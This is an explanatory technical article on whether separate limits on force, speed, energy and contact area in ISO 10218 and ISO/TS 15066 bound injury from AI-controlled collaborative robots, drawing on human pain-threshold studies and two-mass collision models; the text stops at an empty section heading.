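# Do separate limits on force, speed, energy and contact area bound the harm an AI-controlled robot can cause?

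## What robot limits restrict, and what it means for them to bound harm

Industrial robots are programmable mechanical arms that carry tools and parts. For most of their history, factories kept people out of reach of the moving arm, usually with a fence. Over the past two decades, manufacturers have also built lighter arms that work beside people and occasionally touch them. Engineers try to keep this contact harmless by limiting the arm's speed, force and energy, and by setting a minimum area of skin that it can press on. Each of these is normally a per-parameter limit, meaning a maximum or minimum for one quantity, set without regard to the values of the others.

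These limits were developed for robots that repeat movements a person has programmed and watched. In some robots, a learned model now determines the movements, and nobody has seen them all beforehand. Whether separate limits still keep injury below a stated level in these robots depends on what the limits restrict and on a fairly strict definition of "keep below".

### From a command to the motors

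Suppose a robot arm packs boxes next to a worker. Its AI controller, the learned model that chooses the movements, turns camera images into a stream of commands, such as a new target position for the gripper. Before reaching the motors, the commands pass through the safety controller, a separate, certified part of the robot that enforces limits whatever the AI controller commands. Commands within the limits go through. If the arm exceeds a limit, or is about to, the safety controller slows it or triggers a protective stop, which halts all hazardous motion.

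*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental filter that does this on a commercial arm. 500 times a second, the filter calculates the movement closest to the planned one that keeps the arm a minimum distance from the person and the joints within the motors' limits. If no such movement exists, the arm brakes as hard as the motors allow. With the paper's reaction time of 0.15 seconds and deceleration of 2.5 metres per second squared, an arm moving at 1 metre per second still travels 15 cm before it starts to slow and another 20 cm before it stops.

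Parma and colleagues designed their filter to prevent contact. Power and force limiting, by contrast, allows the robot to touch a person as long as force and pressure stay under set values. In this mode, the limits act at different points between the command to the robot and the person's skin.

| Quantity | Everyday meaning | Unit | Where a limit on it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Distance covered each second | metres per second (m/s) | In the safety controller, before contact |
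| Energy | What a moving mass gives up when something stops it; lifting a small apple by 1 m takes about 1 J | joules (J) | Before contact, often as a speed limit worked out from the moving mass |
| Force | How hard the arm pushes; a small apple weighs about 1 N | newtons (N) | In the safety controller, during contact, once sensors register the push |
| Contact area | The patch of skin through which the push passes | square centimetres (cm²) | In the design of the arm, tool and workpiece |
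| Pressure | Force divided by contact area | N/cm² | In design and testing; the robot seldom measures it |

Contact area differs from force, speed and energy. An engineer can increase it by rounding off an edge or adding padding, but the area in a given collision also depends on which part of the robot hits which part of the body, and at what angle. The AI controller can affect this. If it turns a box so that a corner hits first, the contact area shrinks while speed, energy and the force limit stay the same. This is one reason for having both force and pressure limits. In IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the engineer Matthias Umbreit explains that pressure limits matter most for sharp-edged tools and workpieces, and force limits for broad contacts such as a padded arm.

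### The standards and what they leave out

The main rules for industrial robots are in ISO 10218, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026), Part 1, for robot manufacturers, appeared in 2006. Part 2, for the firms that install robots, followed in 2011. Neither gave much detail on robots that touch people, so in 2016 ISO added a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, with limits for contact with the body. ISO published new editions of both parts in February 2025, after nearly eight years of work according to The Robot Report's *ISO 10218 industrial robot safety standard receives major overhaul* (2025). The new Part 2 includes most of ISO/TS 15066.

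The contact limits did not change, because ISO moved the 2016 methods for contact unaltered into an annex of Part 2, as Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026) point out in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*. This is a little surprising, since ISO had said in the 2016 specification that it expected the values to change. The annex lists body-region limits, the highest force or pressure allowed on a given part of the body, for 29 regions. The annex is formally guidance, but the main text now requires installers to measure the forces and pressures that arise in contact, which Hartmann and colleagues count among the real novelties of the edition.

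ISO (2025) also avoids the term "collaborative robot" in Part 2 and allows only an application to count as collaborative. An application is the robot together with its tool, workpiece, task and surroundings. No figure for the arm alone can show whether an application is safe, because the danger may come from the tool or the task. Roberta Nelson Shea of the manufacturer Universal Robots asked a safety conference in 2016 whether an application is acceptable if the robot is "wimpy" but the job is handling a knife (quoted in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*).

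Both parts of the standard cover only working adults in workplaces that the public cannot enter or is not expected to enter. The standard leaves out the hazards of a mobile platform's travel when an arm is mounted on one. Part 2 also excludes service robots within the public's reach, household products, and robots for medicine and care, so a humanoid in someone's kitchen falls outside the standard altogether. An engineer may still use the limits there, since ISO said in 2016 that the principles could be useful elsewhere, but has to show that they suit children, frail people and anyone else in the home.

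Both parts of the standard have been harmonised standards in the European Union since 7 September 2026, so machinery within that scope that is built to them is presumed to meet the safety requirements they cover. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015* (2026) grants this status under the Machinery Directive, which a new regulation replaces on 20 January 2027.

### Brief or sustained, free or trapped

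Tissue tolerates more force and pressure in a short blow than under a steady load, so the standard permits at least twice as much of both in brief contact as in sustained contact. Contact is brief if the force peaks and fades within about half a second, and sustained if it lasts longer.

Harm also depends on whether the body part can move away. When the arm strikes a free hand, some of the arm's energy goes into moving the hand. A hand trapped against a bench cannot recoil, so its tissue absorbs nearly all the energy the robot transfers.

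The official terms for contact conflate how long it lasts with whether the body part is trapped. ISO's 2016 specification defines "quasi-static contact" as contact in which the body part can be clamped, although the term seems to refer to time. It defines "transient contact" as contact in which the body part is not clamped and can recoil. These definitions fit the two most common cases, a passing knock and a hand pinned to a table, but they fit two others badly. An arm can lean steadily on the shoulder of someone who is able to step back, so contact can be sustained without trapping the body part. If an arm strikes a hand resting on a bench and bounces straight off, the contact is brief even though the hand is trapped.

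The blow to the resting hand is the more worrying case. Someone who classifies contact by duration alone will apply the higher force limit for brief contact, and may also choose a speed that assumes the hand can recoil. Zanella and colleagues separate duration from whether the body part can move. In their account, a collision starts with a short impact, after which the arm either pushes a body part that can move or crushes one that cannot. They also observe that the standard's formulas do not model clamping explicitly, and recommend a stricter calculation for body parts that cannot move.

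### From pain to fracture

Limiting harm requires a scale of severity. For blunt contact, the scale runs roughly as follows: touch without discomfort; the pain threshold, which is the load at which a person first reports that pressure has become slightly painful; the most pain a person will tolerate; bruising and other minor injuries; and fractures and lasting damage. The load at which each level begins varies between people and between parts of the body.

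ISO's draft technical report 21260 (ISO, 2025), on contact with moving machinery in general, shows how much limits depend on the severity of harm they accept. For contact that peaks and fades quickly, the draft sets a force limit of 44 N to keep the contact below pain, however often it happens. A second limit of 120 N accepts a raised risk of slight injuries, such as minor bruises, and applies only if the same person experiences such contact no more than once a day. The corresponding energy limits are 0.18 and 1.0 joules per square centimetre of contact. Moving one step up the severity scale therefore allows nearly three times the force and more than five times the energy per square centimetre. These limits are not in effect, because ISO sent the draft back to its committee without publishing it.

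The once-a-day condition makes frequency part of the limit, which a ceiling on force or speed cannot do. The draft excludes contact above the shoulders, contact with sharp edges and corners, and anything that happens after the first contact, such as a fall. The scale therefore ranks only the direct effects of blunt contact. It does not cover injuries from a fall down a flight of stairs, which a nudge well below the pain threshold can cause.

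The body-region limits in ISO 10218 sit near the lower end of the range of harm, because they rest largely on volunteers' reports of when pressure began to hurt. Research on serious injury developed separately, much of it in car safety, and its results were often expressed as energy. The level of harm an engineer has in mind therefore affects which quantity they have good evidence for limiting.

### What counts as a bound

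Limits bound harm at a given level if nothing they permit, in any situation covered, causes more than that level. Put a little more formally: take a set of limits, a set of situations S and a level of harm H. The limits bound harm at H over S if

harm(m, s) ≤ H for every movement m that the limits permit and every situation s in S.

Both instances of "every" matter. If even one permitted movement breaks a finger, the limits do not bound harm at the level of bruising. A thousand harmless trials are therefore not enough to show that the limits do so, unless there is reason to think the trials included the worst case. For a robot that repeats a single programmed path, an engineer can look for the worst points on that path and measure there. An AI controller may produce any movement that the safety controller lets through, including ones it has never produced before, so the search has to cover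 every movement the limits allow.

An engineer who claims that limits bound harm has to specify the situations covered as carefully as the robot's movements. A speed limit restricts the arm but not the person. If the arm moves at 0.25 m/s and a worker walks into it at 1.6 m/s, the walking speed that Parma and colleagues assume in one of their calculations, the arm and the worker collide at a relative speed of 1.85 m/s. The engineer has to state whether the claim covers such collisions.

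Bounding harm is more demanding than the standards' aim of reducing risk to an acceptable level. Limits can achieve that aim without bounding harm if harmful cases are rare enough. The difference matters when a learned model chooses the movements, because the claim that harmful cases are rare is then about the model's behaviour rather than the limits.

Part 1 of ISO 10218 defines a class of small robots, called Class I, by three separate limits: the arm weighs at most 10 kg, pushes with at most 50 N and moves at no more than 250 mm/s. If such an arm pushes with the full 50 N through a flat pad of 10 cm², the pressure is 5 N/cm². If it pushes just as hard through a screwdriver tip of 0.2 cm², the pressure is 250 N/cm², fifty times as much, and the arm is still within all three limits. The limits therefore do not bound pressure, so they cannot bound any harm that pressure causes. ISO uses the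 class to set how reliable the robot's safety functions must be, not to bound harm, and the application still needs its own assessment.

A combined limit, one on a quantity computed from several parameters at once, would catch the screwdriver if the quantity were pressure and the robot had some way of knowing the area. Whether it does is a practical matter, and it points to a confusion that runs through much discussion of robot safety. Three different questions tend to get one answer:

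- Are the values right? A force limit for the hand may be too high for the level of harm it is supposed to prevent.
- Do the limits suffice together? Every value may be sound for its own quantity while some permitted combination still injures, as with the screwdriver.
- Does the robot obey them? A sound and complete set of limits protects nobody if the sensor misses the push or the brakes act too late.

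Answering one of these questions well does not answer the others. For example, certifying the safety controller addresses whether the robot obeys its limits, but not whether 50 N was a sensible force limit or whether someone has since fitted a sharper tool.

An engineer makes these checks in order. The first step is to choose a level of harm, find the force and pressure limits that correspond to it, and convert those into limits on speed and energy. Measurements on the real robot then show how far the calculation can be trusted. Next, the engineer checks the limits in combination, and then over whole sequences of movements, because repeated or continued contact can injure where a single touch would not. Only after these checks is it worth testing what a particular AI controller does within the limits, and adding any limits that are missing.

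## Choosing the level of harm: where the force and pressure limits come from

An engineer who takes the body-region limits from ISO 10218 also accepts the level of harm built into them, which is nominally the onset of pain. The pressure limits come from one experiment on volunteers, and the force limits come mostly from a search of older literature. Later experiments suggest that the limits allow different levels of harm in different parts of the body, and that in most places they are above the load at which people first report pain.

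### The Mainz study and the pressure limits

The pressure limits come from an experiment that the University of Mainz ran for DGUV, the German Social Accident Insurance, and completed in 2014. According to DGUV's *Experimental assessment of pain thresholds in major parts of the human body*, the researchers tested 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66, of whom 57 were men and 40 were metal workers. They measured pain thresholds at 29 points on the body, from the forehead to the calf, in three rounds.

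DGUV's *Pain threshold map* describes the procedure. Vacuum cushions held the volunteer still while an automatic device pressed a square probe, 14 by 14 mm with well-rounded edges, into the skin. The force rose by only 2 to 5 N each second, so volunteers could tell when the feeling of pressure turned into slight pain and push a button at that moment. The device recorded the total force, and a thin film on the probe recorded how the pressure varied across its face.

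Pain thresholds varied widely between volunteers. At the chewing muscle, the median was 15 N, but the most sensitive tenth of volunteers reported pain at 9 N or less and the least sensitive tenth at 26 N or more. At the index finger pad of the non-dominant hand, the median was 58 N, and the corresponding cut-offs were 35 N and 102 N. The median peak pressure under the probe was 66 N/cm² at the chewing muscle (range 34 to 182) and 185 N/cm² at the finger (range 84 to 341). Men and metal workers had higher thresholds than the others, while age made little difference among these adults.

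Peak pressure is much higher than average pressure. If 15 N were spread evenly over the probe's 2 cm², the pressure would be under 8 N/cm², about a ninth of the peak the film recorded. The standard's pressure limits apply to the peak, so an engineer who divides force by contact area will underestimate how close a contact comes to the limits.

ISO set a single limit for each point by taking the 75th percentile of these widely varying pain thresholds, according to *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* (2024), a study by Korean and German researchers. At that pressure, three in four volunteers had already reported pain. The limit is 110 N/cm² for the chewing muscle and 270 N/cm² for the finger pad. At both points, the most sensitive tenth of the Mainz volunteers felt pain at less than a third of the limit. The pressure limits therefore do not keep harm below the pain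 threshold, even for the healthy adults who supplied the data.

### The force limits and the older literature

DGUV's institute for occupational safety had drawn up a first set of limits before the Mainz study was finished. According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, the institute searched the scientific literature and injury databases, and published the results as recommendations for workplaces with collaborative robots. The force limits in ISO's 2016 specification also come from the literature. *Human-Robot Collaboration* (Behrens and Pliske, 2019), a report on tests at the Fraunhofer Institute for Factory Operation and Automation in Magdeburg, calls most of the specification's limits provisional, because no complete set of verified values existed when ISO published it.

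Little research was available for setting force and pressure limits. KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standards work, asked Fraunhofer to find every relevant limit published in German or English since 1945. KAN (2014) reports that the researchers searched 245 databases and libraries and evaluated 1,036 papers. Of these, 100 gave specific relationships between load and effect, and only 37 were relevant to collaborative robots. *From Head to Toe* (Behrens and Elkmann, 2019) adds that few studies had tested impacts on volunteers, and that these did not make clear which level of strain their values referred to.

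As a result, it is uncertain whether the force limits protect against pain or injury. Behrens and Elkmann describe all the limits in the specification's table as set at the onset of pain. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* describes the force limits for brief contact as set at the onset of injury. DGUV mentions both criteria and says the choice depends on the collision risk in the application.

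Behrens and Pliske explain the need for both force and pressure limits by the way pain signals meet in the spinal cord, which passes them on only if their sum crosses a threshold. A few strong signals from a small contact can cross it, and so can many weak signals from a broad one. Their report gives the highest permissible force F for a contact area A as

F(A) = p × A if A is at most A\*, and F(A) = f if A is larger,

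where p is the pressure limit, f is the force limit and A\* is the area at which the force limit takes over. If the pressure were even, A\* would be f/p. For the back of the non-dominant hand, the standard's limits are 140 N and 190 N/cm², which gives 0.74 cm², a circle slightly under 1 cm across. Real contacts press unevenly, so the force limit takes over at some larger area that nobody knows exactly. Behrens and Pliske conclude that engineers have to check both limits.

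### Doubling the limits for brief contact

Experiments from the 1990s, mainly by Yamada and colleagues, were the basis for doubling the limits in brief contact. Volunteers typically reported pain at about twice the load in an impact as under slow squeezing. DGUV describes the factors in the early limits as estimates, and later had them checked.

The table below shows the standard's limits at seven of the 29 points. *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2022) lists the values for sustained contact, and the values for brief contact are twice as high.

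| Body point | Force, sustained (N) | Force, brief (N) | Peak pressure, sustained (N/cm²) | Peak pressure, brief (N/cm²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chewing muscle | 65 | none | 110 | none |
| Shoulder joint | 210 | 420 | 160 | 320 |
| Abdominal muscle | 110 | 220 | 140 | 280 |
| Pelvic bone | 180 | 360 | 210 | 420 |
| Upper arm (deltoid muscle) | 150 | 300 | 190 | 380 |
| Back of the non-dominant hand | 140 | 280 | 190 | 380 |
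| Thigh muscle | 220 | 440 | 250 | 500 |

The chewing muscle has no limits for brief contact because the specification does not permit impacts to the face. The limits for the other points determine how fast the arm may move, since a faster arm produces a higher peak force. If a limit is too high, the speed calculated from it will be too.

### The Fraunhofer tests

Between 2015 and 2019, Fraunhofer ran three studies to replace the provisional values. The researchers tested 112 people at 28 of the standard's 29 points and collected about 29,000 readings. Behrens and Pliske report applying sustained loads with the same device as the Mainz researchers, except that an operator turned a crank to push the probe forward. The volunteer held a switch to release the probe at the first slight pain.

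To test brief loads, the researchers swung a pendulum weighing about 6.5 or 16.5 kg against the body at gradually increasing speeds, up to 1.25 m/s, until the volunteer said "stop". Straps and cushions held the body part in place. Volunteers wore sleep masks and headphones so that they wouldn't see or hear the blow coming and tense their muscles. The team used a copy of the Mainz probe to measure pressure and a foam pad 30 mm across to measure force in blunt contact.

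The team calculated its limits at the 75th percentile, as ISO had, and assumed a workforce that is 70 percent male. For sustained blunt contact, the new force limits are slightly higher than the standard's at the forefinger, palm, back of the hand and shin, equal at the calf, and lower everywhere else. The largest gap is at the shoulder joint, where the new limit is 60 N and the standard's is 210 N. For brief contact outside the head, the new limits are higher than the standard's at the forefinger and palm, equal at the shin and calf, and lower at the other points.

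The new limits on sustained pressure are lower than the standard's at every point. On the palm, for example, the limit falls from 260 to 60 N/cm². Only 11 people took part in this test, so the individual values are uncertain. For brief contact, most of the new pressure limits are lower too, but the limit for the back of the hand is higher, at 470 N/cm².

The results also allow a check on the factor of two. For blunt contact, the ratio of the brief to the sustained force limit ranges from 1.1 at the upper arm to 2.6 at the forefinger pad. Doubling the sustained limit is about right or even cautious for most of the hand, but it sets the brief limit too high for the trunk. At the abdomen, the team's sustained limit is 60 N, so doubling would allow 120 N, but the pendulum tests support only 90 N.

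Men had higher thresholds than women at many points, though not at all of them. To allow for this, the team fitted a curve to the thresholds at each point:

L = exp(b₀ + b₁x) × (q / (1 − q))^a

L is the load at which a share q of the group has reported pain, and x is the share of men in the group. Of the three numbers that come from the data, b₀ sets the general level, b₁ the difference between men and women, and a the spread between individuals. For sustained blunt force on the breastbone, b₀ is 3.61, b₁ is 0.64 and a is 0.30. With q = 0.75 and x = 0.7, the formula gives about 80 N. For a group of only women (x = 0), it gives 51 N. If the engineer wants nine women in ten to feel no pain, q becomes 0.1 and the limit drops to 19 N, compared with the 140 N that the standard allows.

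The choice of percentile thus matters even more here than the difference between men and women. Choosing a percentile means deciding how many people may be slightly hurt, and an engineer can easily overlook this decision because the standard's table lists only the resulting limits.

### The Korean tests

Han and colleagues studied sustained contact in 40 healthy men aged 20 to 29. They tested all 29 points, including the neck muscle that Fraunhofer had left out. An operator slowly pressed a probe against each volunteer, who signalled when he first felt pain and again when he could bear no more. They used a small hard probe to measure pressure and a larger soft rubber one to measure force. The table compares the forces they measured with the Fraunhofer results and the standard's limits for sustained contact. All the experimental values are 75th percentiles.

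| Body point | Standard's limit (N) | First pain, Fraunhofer (N) | First pain, Han and colleagues (N) | Most bearable pain, Han and colleagues (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chewing muscle | 65 | 40 | 31 | 111 |
| Shoulder joint | 210 | 60 | 44 | 247 |
| Abdominal muscle | 110 | 60 | 32 | 141 |
| Pelvic bone | 180 | 90 | 67 | 174 |
| Upper arm (deltoid muscle) | 150 | 100 | 60 | 301 |
| Back of the non-dominant hand | 140 | 150 | 103 | 438 |
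| Thigh muscle | 220 | 140 | 85 | 254 |

In the Korean data, volunteers first felt pain at a force below the standard's limit at every point except the pad of the dominant forefinger, where the two forces are almost equal. The limits correspond to very different levels of pain. On the back of the hand, the limit is moderately above the force at first pain and about a third of the most force volunteers could bear. On the abdomen, it is more than three times the force at first pain and not far below the most they could bear. At the pelvis, it is slightly higher than the force at which three in four of these young men could bear no more.

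The case against the standard's pressure limits is fairly strong. At the thigh, Han and colleagues found first pain at 64 N/cm² and Fraunhofer at 70 N/cm², while the standard allows 250. At the abdomen, they found it at 35 and 50 N/cm², while the limit is 140. Fraunhofer used the same type of device and probe as the Mainz researchers, so the equipment does not obviously explain the gap. One possible cause is that the pressure film did not completely cover the probe's rounded edges, so both German teams had to estimate the missing values, and they used different methods. Fraunhofer began a computer simulation to check its estimates but did not have the budget to finish it.

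The force limits are harder to judge because the shape of the contact changes the result. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* reports impacts on the upper arm and thigh of 37 men aged 19 to 32. The researchers used a pendulum of about 13 kg carrying either a metal cylinder with a radius of 40 mm or a wedge with an edge radius of 5 mm. They started at 0.8 m/s and raised the speed in steps of 0.1 m/s until the volunteer reported pain or the speed reached 2 m/s. The limbs were free to recoil, as they would be in a workplace. The contacts were brief, with the force generally peaking within 30 to 40 milliseconds.

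The wedge caused pain at lower forces than the cylinder. Overall, the study's limits were lower than the standard's and higher than Fraunhofer's. The paper attributes the gap between its results and Fraunhofer's mainly to its larger contact surface and to the limbs being free to move. Contact area may also explain some of the gap between Fraunhofer's limits and the standard's, since a padded robot arm can touch more skin than Fraunhofer's 30 mm pad. But the standard's limits were still the highest when the contact surface was larger and the limb was free, so they are probably above the onset of pain for the upper arm and thigh. The study could not test the pressure limits, because the film sensor gave no reliable readings in such short impacts.

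DGUV passed the Fraunhofer results to the standards committees for the next revision, but ISO kept the 2016 values in the 2025 edition. An engineer who wants to keep contact from going beyond the onset of pain therefore has good reason to use the lower of the Fraunhofer and ISO values at each point on the body.

### Bodies and loads that the tests did not cover

The limits for the head and neck are the least certain. Fraunhofer tested impacts on the forehead, temple and chewing muscle, and proposed limits for them, such as 90 N for a brief blow to the temple. However, the 29 points do not include the eyes, nose, teeth or throat. The doctors advising Fraunhofer ruled out any test on the neck muscle because nerves that control vital functions run close to it. Behrens and Pliske warn that a load there could make a volunteer briefly lose consciousness and fall. The team therefore estimated the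 limits for the neck muscle by multiplying those for the temple by 1.2.

Elsewhere, each limit comes from measurements at one small spot on the body. Pain thresholds can vary considerably over short distances, so a limit measured at one point on the forearm may be too high a few centimetres away. A robot whose AI controller varies its path between tasks can touch the arm in many more places than the researchers tested.

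The volunteers were also healthier than the general public. The Korean researchers excluded people with diabetes, high blood pressure and many other conditions, and DGUV cautions that the Mainz results do not readily transfer to sick people. None of the studies tested children or people past retirement age, although both groups increasingly encounter robots.

People outside the tested population already stand within a robot's reach. In June 2026, for example, a humanoid robot kicked a boy during a martial-arts show at a tourist site in Xinjiang, China. *You have to see this! Child kicked by robot at amusement park* (Johnson, 2026) describes a video in which the robot turns in a circle, raises a leg and hits a child standing close by. According to *China robot attack on a boy mid-show* (TVB News, 2026), the kick struck the boy's abdomen and he bent over in pain, but he had no serious injuries.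 The AI Incident Database, a public register of harm involving AI, lists the robot as probably a Unitree G1 and notes reports that there were no clear barriers between it and the children. The incident is not evidence about AI controllers, because it has not been established what caused the kick or whether software or a member of staff was directing the robot. These studies provide no force limit for the boy's abdomen, and the standard's 110 N limit is meant for working adults.

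The Mainz results also do not apply to points and blades, because the probe had rounded edges and a face of about 2 cm². The standard prohibits sharp surfaces in this mode instead of setting limits for them, and injuries from edges and tools need separate tests.

All the devices pushed straight into the body. Fraunhofer's device for sustained loads measured force along a single axis, so it could not show whether sideways force contributes to pain. The researchers thought perpendicular force was probably the main cause, which is plausible for pressure on the skin. But that assumption is little help in judging the risk from a gripper that bends a finger backwards or twists a wrist, because a modest force could injure the joint without pressing hard on any one spot.

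### Pain as a substitute for injury

The reason to limit slight pain, which few people would call an injury, is that it comes before injury as the load on the skin rises. The onset of pain is the lowest level above mere discomfort that researchers can measure, and a volunteer can stop the test there. A limit at that level should leave a margin before anything is damaged, and setting it doesn't require deliberately injuring people.

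A fair amount of evidence supports this margin. None of the Fraunhofer volunteers suffered any visible injury in the pain tests. From a handful of earlier experiments, the researchers estimated that bruising or swelling begins at about three times the load that first causes pain. Han and colleagues pressed each point until the volunteer could bear no more. They found redness and a few minor bruises, and a specialist judged that nobody needed hospital treatment. They report no skin reaction of grade 3 or above on a five-grade scale, although their photo captions label two examples as grade 3. They conclude that limits based on the most pain people can bear would let robots work more productively at little extra risk.

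This conclusion goes too far for a general limit, because all their volunteers were healthy men in their twenties. The Mainz study also found bruises at much lower loads. Its device stopped at first pain, yet ten people developed small bruises on the pelvis, upper leg or calf. The researchers counted 16 bruises in 12,047 measurements, or about one in 750. All appeared in the second round or later, which suggests that repetition played a part. DGUV still regards the pain threshold as a safe limit for healthy people, which is reasonable if an occasional small bruise is acceptable, but stopping at first pain does not strictly rule out bruising.

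The threefold margin also exists only where the limit actually matches the onset of pain. For a brief blow to the shoulder joint, Fraunhofer's limit is 100 N, so bruising might begin at around 300 N, but the standard allows 420 N. If the estimate holds for the shoulder, a robot could comply with the standard and still leave a bruise.

In a small pilot study, Behrens and Elkmann struck volunteers on the arm and hand until a bruise or swelling appeared, with more than a week between blows. They found that examining the skin by eye missed some injuries and that magnetic resonance imaging was more reliable. Reports that volunteers had no visible injuries are therefore weaker evidence of safety than they seem. One line in the slides puts the thresholds for pain above those for injury, but this is probably a mistake, since the rest of the Fraunhofer work indicates the opposite.

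Pain is also a perception, and DGUV notes that a person's pain threshold varies over time. Illness can remove any link between pain and injury. Someone who takes blood thinners may bruise at a lower load than other people without feeling pain any sooner. A load on the neck that impairs a vital nerve could do serious harm before it hurts much.

KAN proposed two new categories of severity for standards: a harmless range below the onset of pain, and a range of minor injuries, such as small bruises, that heal completely without treatment. It wanted standards to define these categories by the physical load that research has linked to the effect, rather than by pain itself, because pain is a result of the load.

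The study for KAN found no physical quantity that could serve as a general limit for all kinds of load and all parts of the body, and for many loads it was not even known which quantities matter. In two of the impacts that Behrens and Elkmann filmed, for example, a mass of about 16.5 kg was moving at 1.0 or 1.1 m/s. One impact produced a force of 928 N and a peak pressure of 80 N/cm², and the volunteer rated the pain 3 on a standard pain scale. The other produced only 292 N but 366 N/cm², and the rating was 4. Force alone would rank the two impacts in the wrong order, while peak pressure ranks them correctly but differs far more between them than the pain ratings do.

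Behrens and Elkmann found one quantity, power density (the energy delivered per unit of area and time), whose injury threshold did not seem to depend on the shape of the contact. The finding comes from a pilot study with groups of 14, four and three people and covers only the arm and hand. The study for KAN suggested instead that engineers read the expected effect off a chart that combines up to three quantities. Such a chart works only for combinations that somebody has already measured.

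## Turning a force limit into a speed and energy limit

A safety controller can cap an arm's speed before contact, but it cannot set the force of a collision in advance. To apply a force limit, an engineer must calculate the highest speed at which a collision stays within that limit. The standard gives a formula for this that models the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The formula is easy to misuse because the permitted speed depends heavily on whether the body part can move away.

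### Two masses and a spring

Suppose a robot arm is about to hit the back of someone's hand. The model needs the effective mass of each, which is the mass that a robot or body part presents at the point and in the direction of contact. For the robot, the standard estimates it as

m_R = M/2 + m_L,

where M is the total mass of the robot's moving parts and m_L is the payload, meaning the tool and workpiece. Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces*, apply this to the UR10e, an arm from Universal Robots with about 30 kg of moving parts. With no payload, its effective mass is 15 kg.

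*Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction Through Variable Impedance Control Based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023) gives the standard's values for the body. A hand has an effective mass m_H of 0.6 kg and a tissue stiffness k of 75 N/mm, so each millimetre of compression takes 75 N. The hand's force limits are 140 N for sustained contact and 280 N for brief contact.

Let the hand be at rest and the arm approach at speed v. (If the hand is moving too, v is the speed at which the two close on each other.) On contact, the arm compresses the tissue and slows down, while the hand speeds up. Compression is greatest when both move at the same speed, v\*, because until then the arm is still catching up with the hand. If nothing else pushes on either of them, momentum is conserved:

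m_R v = (m_R + m_H) v\*, so v\* = m_R v / (m_R + m_H).

The arm starts with kinetic energy ½m_R v². At greatest compression, the arm and hand together have ½(m_R + m_H)v\*². The difference is the energy E stored in the tissue. Substituting for v\* gives

E = ½μv², where 1/μ = 1/m_R + 1/m_H.

The quantity μ is called the reduced mass, and it is always smaller than the lighter of the two masses. A spring compressed by a distance x pushes back with force F = kx and stores ½kx², which equals F²/2k. Setting the two expressions for E equal gives the peak force and, from it, the permitted speed:

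F = v√(μk), so v_max = F_max / √(μk).

For the 15 kg arm and the 0.6 kg hand, μ is 0.577 kg. With k at 75,000 N/m, √(μk) is 208, so each metre per second of closing speed adds 208 N to the peak force. The 280 N limit for brief contact therefore allows a closing speed of about 1.35 m/s. At that speed, the tissue compresses by 3.7 mm, and the force peaks about 4 milliseconds after contact.

The limit applies to the closing speed, so if a worker's hand moves towards the arm at 1 m/s, the arm may move towards the hand at no more than 0.35 m/s. If the hand moves at a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, the model gives a force of 333 N even when the arm is stationary.

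### A hand that cannot move away

If the hand is trapped against a steel bench, the tissue has to store all the arm's kinetic energy. In the formula, a trapped hand has infinite mass, so 1/m_H drops to zero, μ becomes the full 15 kg, and each metre per second of speed produces 1,061 N. The brief limit then allows 0.26 m/s and the sustained limit 0.13 m/s, as Svarny and colleagues also calculate.

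The standard does not include this version of the formula, because its model assumes that the body part can recoil. *ISO/TS 15066: How Different Interpretations Affect Risk Assessment* (Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues, 2022) lists five ways of assessing a short blow to a trapped hand. In three of them, the engineer uses the formula with the standard's hand mass, an infinite hand mass, or an infinite hand mass and a more exact robot mass. In the other two, the engineer measures the force and compares it with either the sustained or the brief limit.

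Zanella and colleagues describe another reading, which they attribute to the standard itself, in which the engineer switches to the sustained limit but keeps the finite hand mass. The table compares four of these choices for the example. The last column gives the force in the model if the hand turns out to be trapped.

| Hand treated as | Force limit (N) | Permitted speed (m/s) | Energy the arm carries (J) | Force on a trapped hand (N) |
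|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 280 (brief) | 1.35 | 13.6 | 1,430 |
| Free | 140 (sustained) | 0.67 | 3.4 | 710 |
| Trapped | 280 (brief) | 0.26 | 0.52 | 280 |
| Trapped | 140 (sustained) | 0.13 | 0.13 | 140 |

The second row uses the force limit meant for clamping, but the speed is still calculated as if the hand were free to move. At that speed, a trapped hand would take five times the force the limit allows. Treating a trapped body part as free raises the permitted speed by a factor of √(1 + m_R/m_H), which is 5.1 here and grows with the robot's mass.

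Experts disagree about whether the speed limit should be 0.26 or 0.13 m/s where a robot could trap a hand. In the model, the force peaks after about 22 milliseconds, so the blow is brief. Kirschner and colleagues think that the sustained limit, which gives the lower speed, slows a robot unnecessarily if it backs away after a collision, as most collaborative arms do. Zanella and colleagues recommend the sustained limit wherever clamping is possible. The higher speed is reasonable only if the arm reliably releases the hand within half a second.

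Even the lower speed does not guarantee that the force stays under 140 N, because the model has no motors. It treats the arm as a coasting mass. If the motors keep pushing with a steady force P while the tissue compresses, they add energy, and the peak force on a trapped hand becomes

F = P + √(P² + v²m_R k).

With a push of 50 N, the peak force rises from 280 to about 334 N at 0.26 m/s, and from 140 to about 199 N at 0.13 m/s. The hand then remains under whatever force the motors hold, and a speed limit does not restrict that force. Byner, Clever and colleagues (2022) address part of this problem in *An extended two-mass model for clamping hazards in human-robot-collaboration*, where the permitted speed depends on how sensitively the robot detects a collision. They checked the model against collisions with an arm made by their employer, ABB.

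Kirschner and colleagues tested the simpler trapped-hand formula on four commercial robots. They drove each robot into a measuring device that stood in for the hand, at the speed they had calculated for the 280 N limit (between 0.28 and 0.40 m/s). All four robots exceeded the limit, with peak forces of 289 to 427 N in the middle of the test area. They did not test the much higher speeds from the free-hand formula because they expected the force to exceed the device's maximum of 500 N. The trapped-hand formula is therefore a far better starting point than the free-hand one, but it does not bound the force a real robot exerts.

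### Two meanings of "energy limit"

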